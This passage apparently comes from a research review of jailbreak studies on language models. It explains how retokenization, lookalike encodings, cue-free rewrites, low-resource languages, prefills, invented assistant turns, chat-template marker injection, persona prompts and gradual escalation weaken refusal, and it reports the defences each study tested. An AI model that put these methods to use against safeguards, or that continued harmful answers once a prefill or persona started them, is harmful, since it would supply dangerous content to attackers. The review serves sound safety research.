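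Geh and colleagues attribute this to the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining covers so much text that the model learns to understand words even when they are split in unusual ways. Safety training uses far less data, nearly all of it split in the usual way, so it may not carry over to other splits. Researchers call this kind of failure mismatched generalisation.

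An attacker can choose how text is split into tokens only by submitting the tokens directly, which open-weight models and some programming interfaces allow. Like a request disguised by its own wording, this attack is a borderline case of contamination.

Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026), in *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, studied the attack's effects inside OLMo 2 7B. They trained two linear probes on the activation at the last token before the answer, one to separate harmful from benign prompts and another to identify the topic of a harmful prompt. The table gives the probes' accuracy on harmful prompts in percent. The random splits added as many tokens as the attack did.

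| Probe | Usual split | Random split | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful or benign | 100 | 60 | 32 |
| Topic | 76 | 57 | 59 |

The attack hid the topic no more than random splitting did, but it weakened the signal for harmful prompts much more. The researchers then added the refusal direction back while the model responded to 80 attacked prompts that had produced harmful answers. The model refused 79% of them, and the share of harmful answers fell to 5%. Adding a random vector of the same length instead left that share at 92.5%. The model could still refuse these prompts, but the unusual tokens did not trigger the refusal.

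Wolf and colleagues next trained the model to respond to unusually split prompts as it does to normally split ones. When they used only harmless prompts, the model's final-layer activations for unusually split harmful prompts moved about three quarters of the way back to normal, but the attack's success rate fell only from 40% to 31.5%. It dropped sharply only when the training included harmful prompts. This supports the training-coverage explanation, because getting the model to process unusually split prompts more normally was not enough by itself to restore refusal.

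These results still don't show whether the model failed to detect the harm. The probe used activations from a position where they mostly reflect whether the model is about to refuse, so its low accuracy could mean that the model represented the request as harmful but wasn't about to refuse. A probe at the last token of the request could distinguish these two cases.

### When refusal depends on format

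Unusual text can also make a model refuse too much. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, replaced letters with lookalike characters and put the result into a template telling the model that the text was encoded. They did this to 100 harmful requests and to 100 benign requests on matching themes, and calculated

harm gap = (share of harmful requests refused) − (share of benign requests refused)

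In plain text, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of the harmful requests and 10% of the benign ones. With the encoding, it refused 99% of both. On a benchmark with only harmful requests, Llama would score as slightly safer with the encoding than in plain text, although its refusals no longer depended on whether the request was harmful. Qwen2.5-7B refused 91% of the encoded harmful requests and 30% of the encoded benign ones.

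Llama could decode the lookalike characters, so an inability to read them doesn't fully explain why it failed to refuse. The researchers ran the template with ordinary letters and found that the template caused most of the drop in refusals in two of the four models they tested. They do not know why refusals stopped depending on whether a request was harmful. They proposed an explanation based on probes of the models' activations, but withdrew it.

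Comparing harmful requests with matched benign ones can show whether refusal depends on the harm or on some other feature of the text, but not whether a model that answers a harmful request has recognised the harm.

### Requests without trigger words

Models may also respond to the wording of standard test requests. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) examined AdvBench and HarmBench and found that their requests rely heavily on what they call triggering cues, such as "steal" or "without getting caught". Real attackers have little reason to announce their purpose like this. The requests are also repetitive, with over 45% of those in AdvBench nearly identical to another one.

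Golchin and Wetter removed near-duplicate requests, then had GPT-5.1 rewrite each remaining one to remove the cues while keeping its purpose and details. They later added requests from a third dataset, StrongREJECT, which has the same name as the judge. They counted an attack as successful if a judge model rated the answer both unsafe and usable in the real world. When a rewritten request failed, GPT-5.1 could revise it and try again. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over ten models.

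| Dataset | Original request | First rewrite | Last revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.9 | 87.5 | 96.5 |
| HarmBench | 10.6 | 79.1 | 91.6 |
| StrongREJECT | 3.5 | 88.1 | 98.0 |

By the last revision, the rate was between 90% and 100% for every model on every dataset, including for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, which had answered about 1% or fewer of the original StrongREJECT requests. After the first rewrite alone, Gemini 3 Pro answered 86% of the StrongREJECT requests and Claude Sonnet 4 answered 74%. These first-rewrite results better measure the effect of wording, because later figures also reflect repeated attempts guided by earlier failures.

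Besides changing the vocabulary, the rewriting moved people, institutions and events into invented settings such as game worlds, and fiction is itself a jailbreak technique. Golchin and Wetter attribute the whole increase to the missing cues, but they did not test the two changes separately. Testing the original wording in a fictional setting, and removing the cues without adding fiction, would show how much each change contributes.

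It is also unclear whether the models missed the harm. The judge was given the original request's harmful purpose, but the model being tested received only the rewritten version. Some rewritten requests may have been so ambiguous that a careful person would not have called them harmful either. One could test this by asking people to judge the purpose from the rewritten requests alone, then measuring the model's harmfulness signal on the requests they still found harmful. If that signal is weak, the model probably relied on the words removed in rewriting to recognise harm.

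This result means that a low success rate on these safety benchmarks mainly shows that a model refuses bluntly worded requests, and reveals little about how it will treat the same aims in neutral language. A better benchmark would contain blunt and neutral versions of each harmful request, along with harmless requests that use alarming words. The problem may also affect research on activations, since a harmfulness or refusal vector computed from bluntly worded requests could partly represent their vocabulary.

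### Harmful requests in other languages

Translating a request removes familiar English cues, but a multilingual model still understands the meaning. In 2023, researchers reported a 79% jailbreak rate on GPT-4 using low-resource languages, which have little training data. Simple translation now makes little difference in leading models. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) repeated an older multilingual test on 13 models from 2025 and 2026. For all the frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, the rate of unsafe answers in low-resource languages was within one percentage point of the rate in high-resource ones.

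Some models still have a safety gap between English and other languages. *AfriGuard* (2026) compared prompts in African languages with their English translations and found that models with stronger safety in English often had larger gaps. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) found that attacks on GPT-4o mini, an older small model, succeeded 18% of the time in English and 41% in Yoruba. Some other models seemed safer in Yoruba than in English because they understood so little Yoruba. One of them, Aya 101, had a comprehension score of only 0.28.

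Poor comprehension can also make a model look less safe than it is. Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra (2026), in *Minionese*, reported a 100% success rate for Yoruba translations on Llama-3.1-8B, but they counted any answer that was not a refusal as a success, even if it misunderstood the question. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested the same model on 75 requests that it could attempt in all six languages tested, and counted unsafe answers. There were none in English and five to eight in each other language, including Yoruba, for an overall rate of 9.3%. The two studies used different requests and judges, but a difference this large suggests that many non-refusals in Yoruba contain nothing harmful.

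Ifebi and colleagues also looked for the harm signal inside three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, across 18 languages. They treat refusal as a threshold: the model refuses when

r·h > τ

where h is the activation, r the refusal direction and τ a fixed level. In languages with a moderate amount of training data, such as Turkish and Hindi, probes could usually tell harmful from harmless requests, even where the models often answered the harmful ones. On this account, the models represented the harm, but too little of that representation lay along r to pass the threshold. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) reached a similar conclusion, finding that harmfulness remained decodable in lower-resource languages while refusal declined.

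This is the best evidence in any of these cases that models recognise harm and answer anyway, but it is not conclusive. Ifebi and colleagues trained a new probe for each language, and such a probe can detect information that the model does not use. A stronger test would be to amplify the harm signal that the probe detected and check whether the model begins to refuse.

In Yoruba and Zulu, probe accuracy fell nearly to chance in the late layers. The models may have missed the harm in these languages, but they may also have understood too little of the request to give a useful answer.

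## Text the model treats as the start of its own answer

A model may answer even a plainly worded harmful request if someone else writes the first words of the answer. The model has no record of which tokens it generated, so words that a person places in the assistant's turn produce the same activations as identical words that the model generated.

The opening has so much influence because the model builds an answer one token at a time. For a request x and an answer with tokens y₁ to y_T, the probability of the whole answer is the product

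P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

Refusal training can make a harmful answer rare by lowering only the probabilities of the first few tokens. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of opening with words of agreement, and a 95% chance of giving the harmful answer once it has opened that way. It will then answer harmfully about 1% of the time. If someone else supplies the opening, the rate rises to 95%. The model is likely to continue because most pretraining text is coherent, and a text that begins a list of steps usually goes on to complete it.

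### Prefills, invented turns and imitation markers

With a prefill, the model continues an answer that someone else has begun. An invented assistant turn is a complete earlier reply that the model never gave. A new user message follows it, so the model starts another answer and has another chance to refuse. Many programming interfaces accept invented turns because applications normally send the whole conversation with each request. A many-shot prompt can contain hundreds of invented turns.

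Chat websites do not let users write the assistant's turns, but Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Dialogue Injection Attack* that users can sometimes get around this restriction. If a user types text that imitates the chat template's markers, and the service converts those imitations into the real special tokens, the model receives one message as several turns. Meng and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command. A service can prevent it by encoding everything a user types as ordinary text.

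### Shallow alignment

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) argues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which it calls shallow safety alignment.

The researchers first showed that an opening can also make a model safer. Given 330 harmful requests, the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has had no refusal training, answered 68.6% harmfully. When the researchers began its answers with a short apology and refusal, the rate fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect just by teaching a model to open with a refusal. Consistent with this, the chat version of Llama-2-7B began with one of two stock phrases in 96.1% of cases.

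Qi and colleagues then compared chat models with their base models token by token. They had a jailbroken GPT-3.5 Turbo write harmful answers to the requests and ran both models over the same text. At each position k, they measured the difference between the models' next-token predictions as a Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_k = Σ_v p_k(v) · log [p_k(v) / q_k(v)]

Here p_k(v) is the probability that the chat model gives to token v after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and q_k(v) is the base model's. The divergence is zero when the two models' predictions are identical. For both Llama-2 and Gemma, it was much larger over the first few tokens than later.

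Divergence probably declines somewhat under any training, because a longer text leaves any model with fewer plausible next words. But Qi and colleagues trained a version of Llama-2 differently, and its divergence was much higher at later tokens, so the low values were not inevitable.

In a more direct test, the researchers prefilled Llama-2-7B-Chat's answer with the first five tokens of a harmful one, and the attack success rate rose from near zero to 42.1%. With 40 tokens it was 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the increase. Even the base model failed to give a harmful answer to about a third of these requests, so the chat model did not necessarily resist in the remaining 43% of cases.

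Fine-tuning experiments also suggest that the first few tokens of an answer matter for safety. After six training steps on harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9%, and its predictions changed most at the first few tokens. In a separate comparison, ordinary fine-tuning on such examples produced a rate of 88.9%, but the rate was 4.6% when the researchers strongly penalised changes to the model's predictions for the first five tokens and only weakly penalised changes for later ones.

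Qi and colleagues trace the problem to both stages of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning, people have no natural reason to write an example answer that starts to help with a crime and then refuses. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it has little chance to learn to turn back from one.

The strength of the effect varies by model. In *No Free Lunch for Defending Against Prefilling Attack by In-Context Learning*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) tested six-token prefills on nine small open models, using requests from AdvBench. A trained judge rated the attack successful 87% to 95% of the time on the Falcon, Mistral and Vicuna models, but only 18% to 31% of the time on the four Llama models. Llama-3.1-8B's rate rose from 22.9% to 73.1% when the researchers counted every answer without a refusal phrase as a success,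 so checking only for refusal phrases can greatly exaggerate how often prefills work.

### Training on answers that recover

If refusal fails because the model has never seen a bad opening followed by a refusal, the obvious remedy is to train it on some. Qi and colleagues wrote 256 examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. Half the time, the model learned to refuse at once. The other half, it saw between 1 and 100 tokens of the harmful answer and learned to refuse from there, by minimising

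−log P(r | x, h₁, …, h_k)

The training also included ordinary instructions paired with the model's own earlier answers, to change its other behaviour as little as possible. The table shows attack success rates in percent on the same 330 requests.

| Attack | Llama-2-7B-Chat | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| 5 prefilled tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| 10 prefilled tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| 20 prefilled tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
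| 40 prefilled tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Optimised suffix | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| Repeated sampling at varied settings | 54.9 | 11.3 |

Recovery training only slightly reduced Llama-2's general usefulness. In a standard comparison with an older model, judges preferred Llama-2's answers 51.8% of the time before the training and 49.5% after it.

The improvement on attacks without prefills supports the shallow-alignment argument. Attackers usually optimise suffixes to make the model open with words of agreement, and repeated sampling sometimes produces such an opening by chance. In both cases, a model that can recover from that opening can still refuse. But the suffix attack still worked about half as often as before, so either the model did not always recover or some suffixes work in another way. The longest prefill tested was well within the 100 tokens covered by the training, so it is unclear how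 the model would handle a longer one.

Xue and colleagues tried the same idea without changing the weights. They put examples in the prompt in which an assistant begins to comply, then uses a word such as "however" and refuses. On AdvBench, these examples cut the success rate of prefills on Vicuna-7B from 92.5% to 15.2%. With examples of immediate refusal, the rate was 93.7%, which suggests that the model copies the position of a refusal as well as the refusal itself.

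But the benefit was uneven. Mistral-7B's rate fell only from 95.4% to 84.8%, and Vicuna-7B's rate hardly changed on another benchmark, SorryBench. Most of the models also refused many more harmless questions when given these examples.

### The effect of one space

A single space at the end of the chat template can change how a model begins its answer and lead it to comply with harmful requests. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, noticed this in Vicuna-7B through an error in another experiment. Over 100 requests, the space raised Vicuna-7B's rate of harmful answers from 3% to 100%, ChatGLM-6B's from 8% to 62% and Mistral-7B's from 21% to 58%, but Llama-2 stayed at 0% and Llama-3 reached only 3%. Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a refusal phrase as harmful, and found that this label was correct for 74 of the 80 answers they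 checked by hand.

Their explanation is that tokenizers usually join a space to a neighbouring word in English text, so a space rarely appears as its own token. In a sample of web text, the token after a lone space was most often a number. With the extra space, many of the models began their answers with a number, as though starting a list, where an apology would be out of place. Llama-2 and Llama-3 did not. An opening can therefore weaken refusal without expressing agreement or containing harmful content, just by making a different kind of text more likely.

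### Attention heads that continue and heads that refuse

If pretraining favours continuing a text and safety training favours refusing, different parts of the model might produce these two tendencies. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for those parts in Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. They compared two prompts with the same harmful request and the same phrase inviting a continuation. The models usually refused when the phrase was inside the user's message, and complied much more often when it was outside.

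To find the attention heads responsible, Deng and colleagues copied one head's activation at a time from the run with the jailbreak prompt into the run with the ordinary prompt, and measured how the next-token predictions changed. Only a few heads had much effect. The researchers then switched off each of these heads under the jailbreak prompt. They called a head a safety head if switching it off made the jailbreak work more often, and a continuation head if it made the jailbreak work less often.

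Amplifying the heads had the opposite effects. The table shows the jailbreak's percentage success rate on Llama-2 before and after the researchers amplified three heads of each kind.

| Request set | Unchanged | Safety heads amplified | Continuation heads amplified |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0 | 4.4 | 64.2 |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0 | 16.0 | 63.0 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0 | 16.0 | 92.0 |

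The safety heads had different functions in Llama-2 and Qwen. Deng and colleagues adapted Zhao and colleagues' test, which separates a model's judgement of harm from its refusal. Switching off Llama-2's safety heads cut the share of harmful requests it recognised from 89.0% to 51.5%, so these heads seem to help it detect harm. Switching off Qwen's safety heads left recognition at 97.1%. Strongly amplifying them lowered it to 44.6%, apparently because the model began to refuse the test question itself. Qwen's safety heads therefore seem to produce refusals after other parts of the model have recognised harm.

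The results show that both kinds of head affect this jailbreak, but they do not fully support the name "continuation head". Deng and colleagues identified these heads by their effect on harmful answers and did not show that the same heads drive the continuation of ordinary text. They also cut answers off after 32 tokens, too early to see whether a model would have started refusing later in its answer. Both models they tested are small, and the heads' roles may differ in larger ones.

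### Answers limited to one letter

An instruction about format can also determine how an answer begins. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, tested this on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave the questions to Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B in the usual form, which asks for one letter, and as open questions without the options. Llama refused about 10% of the open questions and Qwen about 1%. In the letter format, the models almost never refused, and they answered the questions they had refused in open form about as accurately as the others.

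The researchers traced this to the instruction to reply with only a letter. For questions that Llama had refused more often than not when asked in open-ended form, they measured the probability that its answer would begin with "I", the first token of 99.5% of its refusals. Adding the instruction lowered this from about 0.5 to 0.05. Only telling the model that the question was multiple-choice left the probability between 0.34 and 0.52. The instruction worked equally well in the system prompt and in the user's message. It contains nothing harmful, but it is a contaminant by this report's definition because removing it brings back much of the refusal.

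Epifantsev and colleagues propose that the model selects an answer letter before a refusal can develop. They read Llama's prediction at each layer with a tuned lens, a trained version of the logit lens. In the letter format, the correct letter emerged sharply between layers 15 and 18. With open questions, the refusal token emerged more gradually, from layer 11 to layer 25. The researchers also switched off the ten heads that contributed most to the answer letters. The correct letter's probability fell from 0.77 to about 0.65, and the refusal token's rose from below 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads changed little. In Qwen, switching off the top heads did not restore the refusal token.

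The head test shows some competition between letters and refusal in Llama, but competition explains only part of the effect, since most of the refusal did not return. At layer 11, before the correct letter had emerged, the cosine similarity between Llama's activations and the refusal direction was already about 0.035 in the letter format, compared with 0.11 to 0.12 for the open questions. Choosing the letter therefore can't have caused this difference. The instruction may weaken the refusal signal directly, or the extra text in the prompt may move the activations in other directions, which would also lower the cosine.

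A single letter gives an attacker little help, because the question already supplies all four options. The finding matters more for evaluation, because a high score on such a benchmark shows that a model has hazardous knowledge but provides almost no evidence of whether it would share that knowledge when asked an open question.

### The same words as a dialogue

With invented turns, the model writes its whole answer, but the conversation shows it as having already agreed. The text of those turns might influence the model wherever it appears, or the apparent agreement might matter because it is presented as the model's own. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of presenting 50 harmful requests to four open models of 8 to 120 billion parameters: the final request alone, the whole conversation as one block in the user's message, and the same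 conversation as separate user and assistant turns.

A judge model scored the answers from 0 to 5. A score of 4 means nearly complete instructions that a competent person could follow with a little more research, and 5 means a detailed guide that a novice could use. The table shows the percentage of requests that reached each level, averaged over the four models.

| Format | Score of 4 or 5 | Score of 5 |
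|---|---|---|
| Final request alone | 37.5 | 9.0 |
| Everything in one block | 73.5 | 29.0 |
| Simulated dialogue | 97.5 | 90.0 |

Adding the surrounding text in one block nearly doubled the share of answers scoring 4 or 5, so content has a large effect even when no earlier turn seems to come from the model. Only the block and the dialogue contain the same words. Compared with the block, the dialogue format raised that share by another 24 percentage points and the share scoring 5 by 61 points. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that the model continues as though it had already accepted the premise, because refusing would make the conversation inconsistent.

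That is plausible, but the comparison probably overstates the effect of apparent agreement. The researchers had found these conversations through an automated search that tested them against the same models as dialogues, not as blocks of text. Turning a dialogue into a block also moves any system message into the user's turn, where the model may give it less weight. A cleaner test would keep the dialogue format but replace the assistant's agreement with neutral replies.

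### Removing prefills from the interface

A provider can stop prefills without retraining its model by rejecting any request that ends with an assistant message. Anthropic confirms in its release notes for 5 February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 does not support prefills. Kien Do, a developer at the security company TrendAI, reports that the change applies to all Claude 4.6 models. cormierjohn, a user of the data platform Databricks, reports the same kind of rejection for Claude Opus 4.7 in *FMAPI Anthropic endpoint rejects requests with trailing assistant message*. OpenAI's interface also blocks prefills. According to Do, an OpenAI engineer explained on the company's forum that the feature "gets around some of our policy/safety training".

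Developers who used prefills to set an answer's format need another method. According to Do, Anthropic now directs them to structured outputs, a feature that enforces a format without a prefill.

In Do's tests, each model received 420 attempts to obtain malicious code or its system prompt. Among the models that accepted prefills, success rates ranged from 0.5% on GPT-4o-mini to 15.7% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with Claude Sonnet 4 at 8.3%. Many of the successful attempts combined a prefill with an invented agreement earlier in the conversation, so these rates don't measure prefills alone. They also combine two different failures, revealing a system prompt and answering a harmful request. Three other models had a rate of zero because their interfaces rejected prefills, so the tests don't show whether the models themselves would have resisted the attack.

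The protection depends on where a model runs. According to Do, Microsoft's Azure service accepted prefills for GPT-4o although OpenAI's own interface did not, and Google's cloud platform accepted them for some models but not others. A company that moves to another provider can therefore lose the protection without changing models.

Blocking prefills also leaves other routes open, because users can still ask for an answer in a restrictive format and applications still need to send earlier turns. Anthropic's restriction on editing earlier turns applies only when a request sends back the model's reasoning, so it doesn't generally test whether the model wrote the replies attributed to it.

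For open-weight models, the remedy works only if whoever runs the model applies it, and common hosting programs accept prefills by default. Recovery training protects these models better because it changes the weights, but it can be undone. Qi and colleagues found that their recovery-trained model was still vulnerable to fine-tuning on harmful examples.

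## Personas and long conversations

When a model continues a prefilled agreement, it may be inferring what kind of person is speaking. Most pretraining text comes from some speaker or author, so predicting the next words well depends on what that person is like. Someone who has just agreed to help with a crime will probably go on helping. An instruction to play a criminal is stronger evidence about the speaker, and a long conversation may supply such evidence gradually, without anyone asking for a change of character.

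### One character among many

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) develop this idea, which they credit to several earlier writers, into a general account of chat models. In their account, a model learns during pretraining to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional heroes and science-fiction robots. Post-training, which includes refusal training, then selects and refines one of them, a helpful character called the Assistant. The model answers users by predicting what the Assistant would say, so it refuses when the Assistant would. Text that makes another character more likely could therefore remove a refusal without changing the weights or giving the model a reason to comply.

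Some of the evidence comes from models fine-tuned to slip security flaws into code, which also began to express a wish to harm people. This did not happen when the training prompts openly asked for flawed code, presumably because writing bad code on request is no sign of malice. In a prefill experiment, Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words that implied a secret goal, and the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example in stories about AI takeover. Post-training is unlikely to have rewarded that goal, so it probably came from fictional AIs in the pretraining text. *Many Are My Names* (2026) found that steering with features tied to storytelling moved a model's activations from the Assistant towards role-played characters. The model may therefore use some of the same machinery to separate the Assistant from a role as it does to separate the Assistant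 from a story.

Optimised suffixes are harder to explain this way, because it is difficult to imagine a character who becomes more helpful after reading gibberish. Marks and colleagues suggest that such strings exploit faults in the model that make it portray the Assistant badly, much as a drunk author might write a character badly. This is consistent with the finding by Arditi and colleagues that one such suffix drew attention heads away from the harmful request. But the account becomes hard to test if every result that doesn't fit can be attributed to a fault. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour personas explain.

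### The Assistant Axis

If the Assistant is one character among many, its activations should differ from those of other characters in some consistent way. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for that difference in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, from editor and lawyer to ghost and hive, with five system prompts for each, and asked 240 questions under every prompt. A judge model discarded answers that did not play the role. The researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role, and did the same for answers the model gave as itself. The axis is another difference in means:

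v = (mean activation of the default Assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

A high projection onto v means that the model is close to its default character, and a low one that it has moved away.

One can compute such a difference for any set of roles, so its existence alone proves little. Lu and colleagues therefore also left out the Assistant and found the direction along which the remaining role vectors varied most. In each model, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the axis at the middle layer. The roles fell in much the same order along it in all three models, with evaluators and analysts towards one end and bards and ghosts towards the other. The default Assistant lay almost at the analysts' extreme. The similarity between models makes a coincidence unlikely, although a different list of roles could have produced a different main direction.

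The axis seems to exist before post-training. When the researchers added it to two base models and had them complete sentences about their own purpose, the models described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling. Steering chat models away from the Assistant made them more likely to adopt a role completely. When a system prompt told Qwen to act as an economist, it normally still described itself as a language model from Alibaba, but after steering it wrote that it was born in São Paulo.

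### How persona affects harmful answers

To test whether persona affects safety, Lu and colleagues gave models 1,100 harmful questions, each paired with a system prompt that assigned a character likely to answer it. These persona jailbreaks succeeded between 65.3% and 88.5% of the time, depending on the model. The questions alone drew harmful answers between 0.5% and 4.5% of the time.

Steering towards the Assistant made harmful answers much rarer. In most cases the model gave a harmless answer on the same subject instead of refusing. When the steered Llama was asked, as an eco-extremist, how to disrupt a business, it suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Adding a refusal direction, by contrast, makes models decline even harmless requests. The Assistant Axis therefore seems to control which character answers, and refusal is only one of that character's behaviours.

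Persona can also change how well other attacks work. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) gave target models various personas and attacked them with optimised suffixes. Success depended strongly on which persona the model had when it answered. Including the persona in the search for a suffix did not improve the attacks, and 79.6% of the suffixes came out identical.

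Lu and colleagues also tested whether distance along the axis predicts harm. They first gave the model one of the 275 roles and an unrelated question, and measured its projection onto the axis. In the next turn, they asked a harmful question. The further the model had been from the Assistant, the more often it answered harmfully. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, which, when squared, means that distance accounts for about 15% to 27% of the variation. Much of the rest depends on the role. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Harmful answers were very rare close to the Assistant end. The role prompt stayed in the context for both turns, so it may have caused the distance and the harmful answers separately.

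### Whether drift accumulates

A model can also move along the axis when nobody assigns it a role. Lu and colleagues had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns. The target models stayed near the Assistant when discussing coding or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness.

Messages could cause this either by moving the model a step from its current position or by setting its position afresh each time. The researchers tested this with about 15,000 user messages per model, using a numerical summary of each message's meaning to predict the model's position in its next answer. The latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in position, but only 10% of the variation in the change since the previous answer. If each message added a step, the messages should have predicted that change much better. The model's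 position therefore depends mostly on what the user has just written.

Drift can still accumulate in the conversation itself. After ten turns about machine consciousness, a user writes messages that no one would send at the start, and these messages reflect much of the earlier conversation. A cleaner test would place the same message after histories of different lengths.

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) used coding sessions donated by developers to test how long conversations affect a model's persona. They copied the context at several points, asked the model the same short questions after each copy, and compared its answers with those given after meaningless filler of the same length. A judge model scored how closely each answer kept to the usual assistant manner, from 0 to 3. In 17 of 23 models, the score was at least 0.30 lower after the real session than after the filler.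 The drop was often present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily afterwards. Inserting one short exchange, with a reminder of the assistant's identity and an example answer, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models measured.

The changes were mild. In a typical case, a model named Python as its favourite language where it would normally have denied having preferences. Ding and colleagues measured manner, not compliance with harmful requests, so their results do not show that long coding sessions are dangerous. The results are consistent with Lu and colleagues' regression, in which length alone did not steadily push a model away from its default.

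Drift is also reversible. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Qwen played a broker of illegal financial information and consistently answered unethical questions. The user then asked for ordinary explanations and practical advice, and the projection returned to the Assistant's range. Qwen refused the next harmful question in half of the repeated runs, although the role instruction was still in its context.

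### Activation capping

If harm is rare near the Assistant end, a developer could try to keep the model there. Lu and colleagues did this by setting a floor, τ, under the projection:

h ← h − v·min(h·v − τ, 0)

Suppose v has length 1 and the floor is 3. If the projection h·v is 1, min(1 − 3, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 3. If the projection is 5, min(5 − 3, 0) = 0 and the activation does not change. Unlike an ordinary steering vector, which alters every activation, capping alters only those whose projection is below the floor.

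The researchers measured projections over many default and role-played answers and set the floor at the 25th percentile, which was close to the default Assistant's average. They applied the floor at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. Harmful answers to persona jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Scores on tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few rose slightly.

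With a 60% reduction, a jailbreak that succeeded 65% to 88% of the time before capping would still succeed roughly 26% to 35% of the time. Lu and colleagues chose the layers and the floor by comparing results on these same tests, so capping may do somewhat worse on new ones.

They then replayed several conversations that had gone wrong, with the same user messages. In one, Llama had endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. With capping, it identified the user's distress and suggested contact with other people. These are a few selected cases, but they involve a kind of harm that refusal tests seldom cover, because the user never asks for anything forbidden.

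Capping cannot correct behaviour that does not depend on the axis. *Social Priors* (2026) reports that fine-tuned models had moved away from the Assistant along Lu and colleagues' axis, with the most antisocial model moving furthest. Capping the models along this axis did not change how much they endorsed the world described in their training, so the movement accompanied the change in these models but did not cause it.

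### The persona attributed to the user

A model's responses can depend on its picture of the user as well as its picture of itself. In *Who's asking?* (2024), Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues built steering vectors for user traits, such as altruism and selfishness, from yes-or-no questions in the user's voice. They tested the vectors mainly on Llama 2 13B, with 100 harmful requests that another model had reworded to make the harm less obvious, which left about a tenth of them harmless. Without steering, the model answered or showed willingness to answer 39% of the requests. Subtracting the "selfish" vector raised the rate to 52%.

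Describing the user in words worked less well. Putting statements about the user's good character before the request tended to increase refusals, even of harmless requests. Only statements that the user was curious clearly raised the answer rate.

To see why the vector worked, the researchers used Patchscopes to have the model describe the requests. With the "selfish" vector subtracted, the model interpreted them more charitably, for instance describing a request for misinformation as a plan for a "fictional study" that would teach readers to think critically. Steering the user's persona may therefore change how the model interprets a request's purpose, as well as how readily it refuses.

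Ghandeharioun and colleagues stress that this worked better than steering refusal directly, which raised the rate only to about 42%. But the comparison depends on a weak refusal vector, which they built from questions about whether to respond. It had far less effect than Arditi and colleagues' ablation had on the same model without a system prompt. The "selfish" and refusal vectors also overlapped heavily, with a cosine similarity of 0.88. The experiment shows that the user's apparent character affects refusal, but not that it matters more than the refusal direction.

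### Gradual escalation

An attacker can also approach a harmful subject gradually, without using a persona. *MT-JailBench* (2026) describes such attacks as spreading the harmful aim over a conversation in which each message may look harmless. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that these conversations exposed more weaknesses than single adversarial messages with the same aims.

One well-known method, Crescendo, starts with an innocuous question about the subject and then builds on the model's own answers. To study how this affects the model's activations, Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, took five Crescendo conversations that had ended in a harmful answer. They kept each answer word for word and varied how many of the earlier exchanges preceded it. They used classifiers to count how many of the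 answer's tokens had activations like those of harmful text. They had trained the classifiers on single exchanges, where they were more than 99% accurate.

As the researchers restored more of the conversation, the classifiers labelled fewer of the answer's tokens harmful. The largest drop usually came with the first restored exchange. When the researchers replaced the whole conversation with a blunt request for the harmful content, the share of tokens labelled harmful rose sharply. The answer was the same each time, so the differences came entirely from the earlier text.

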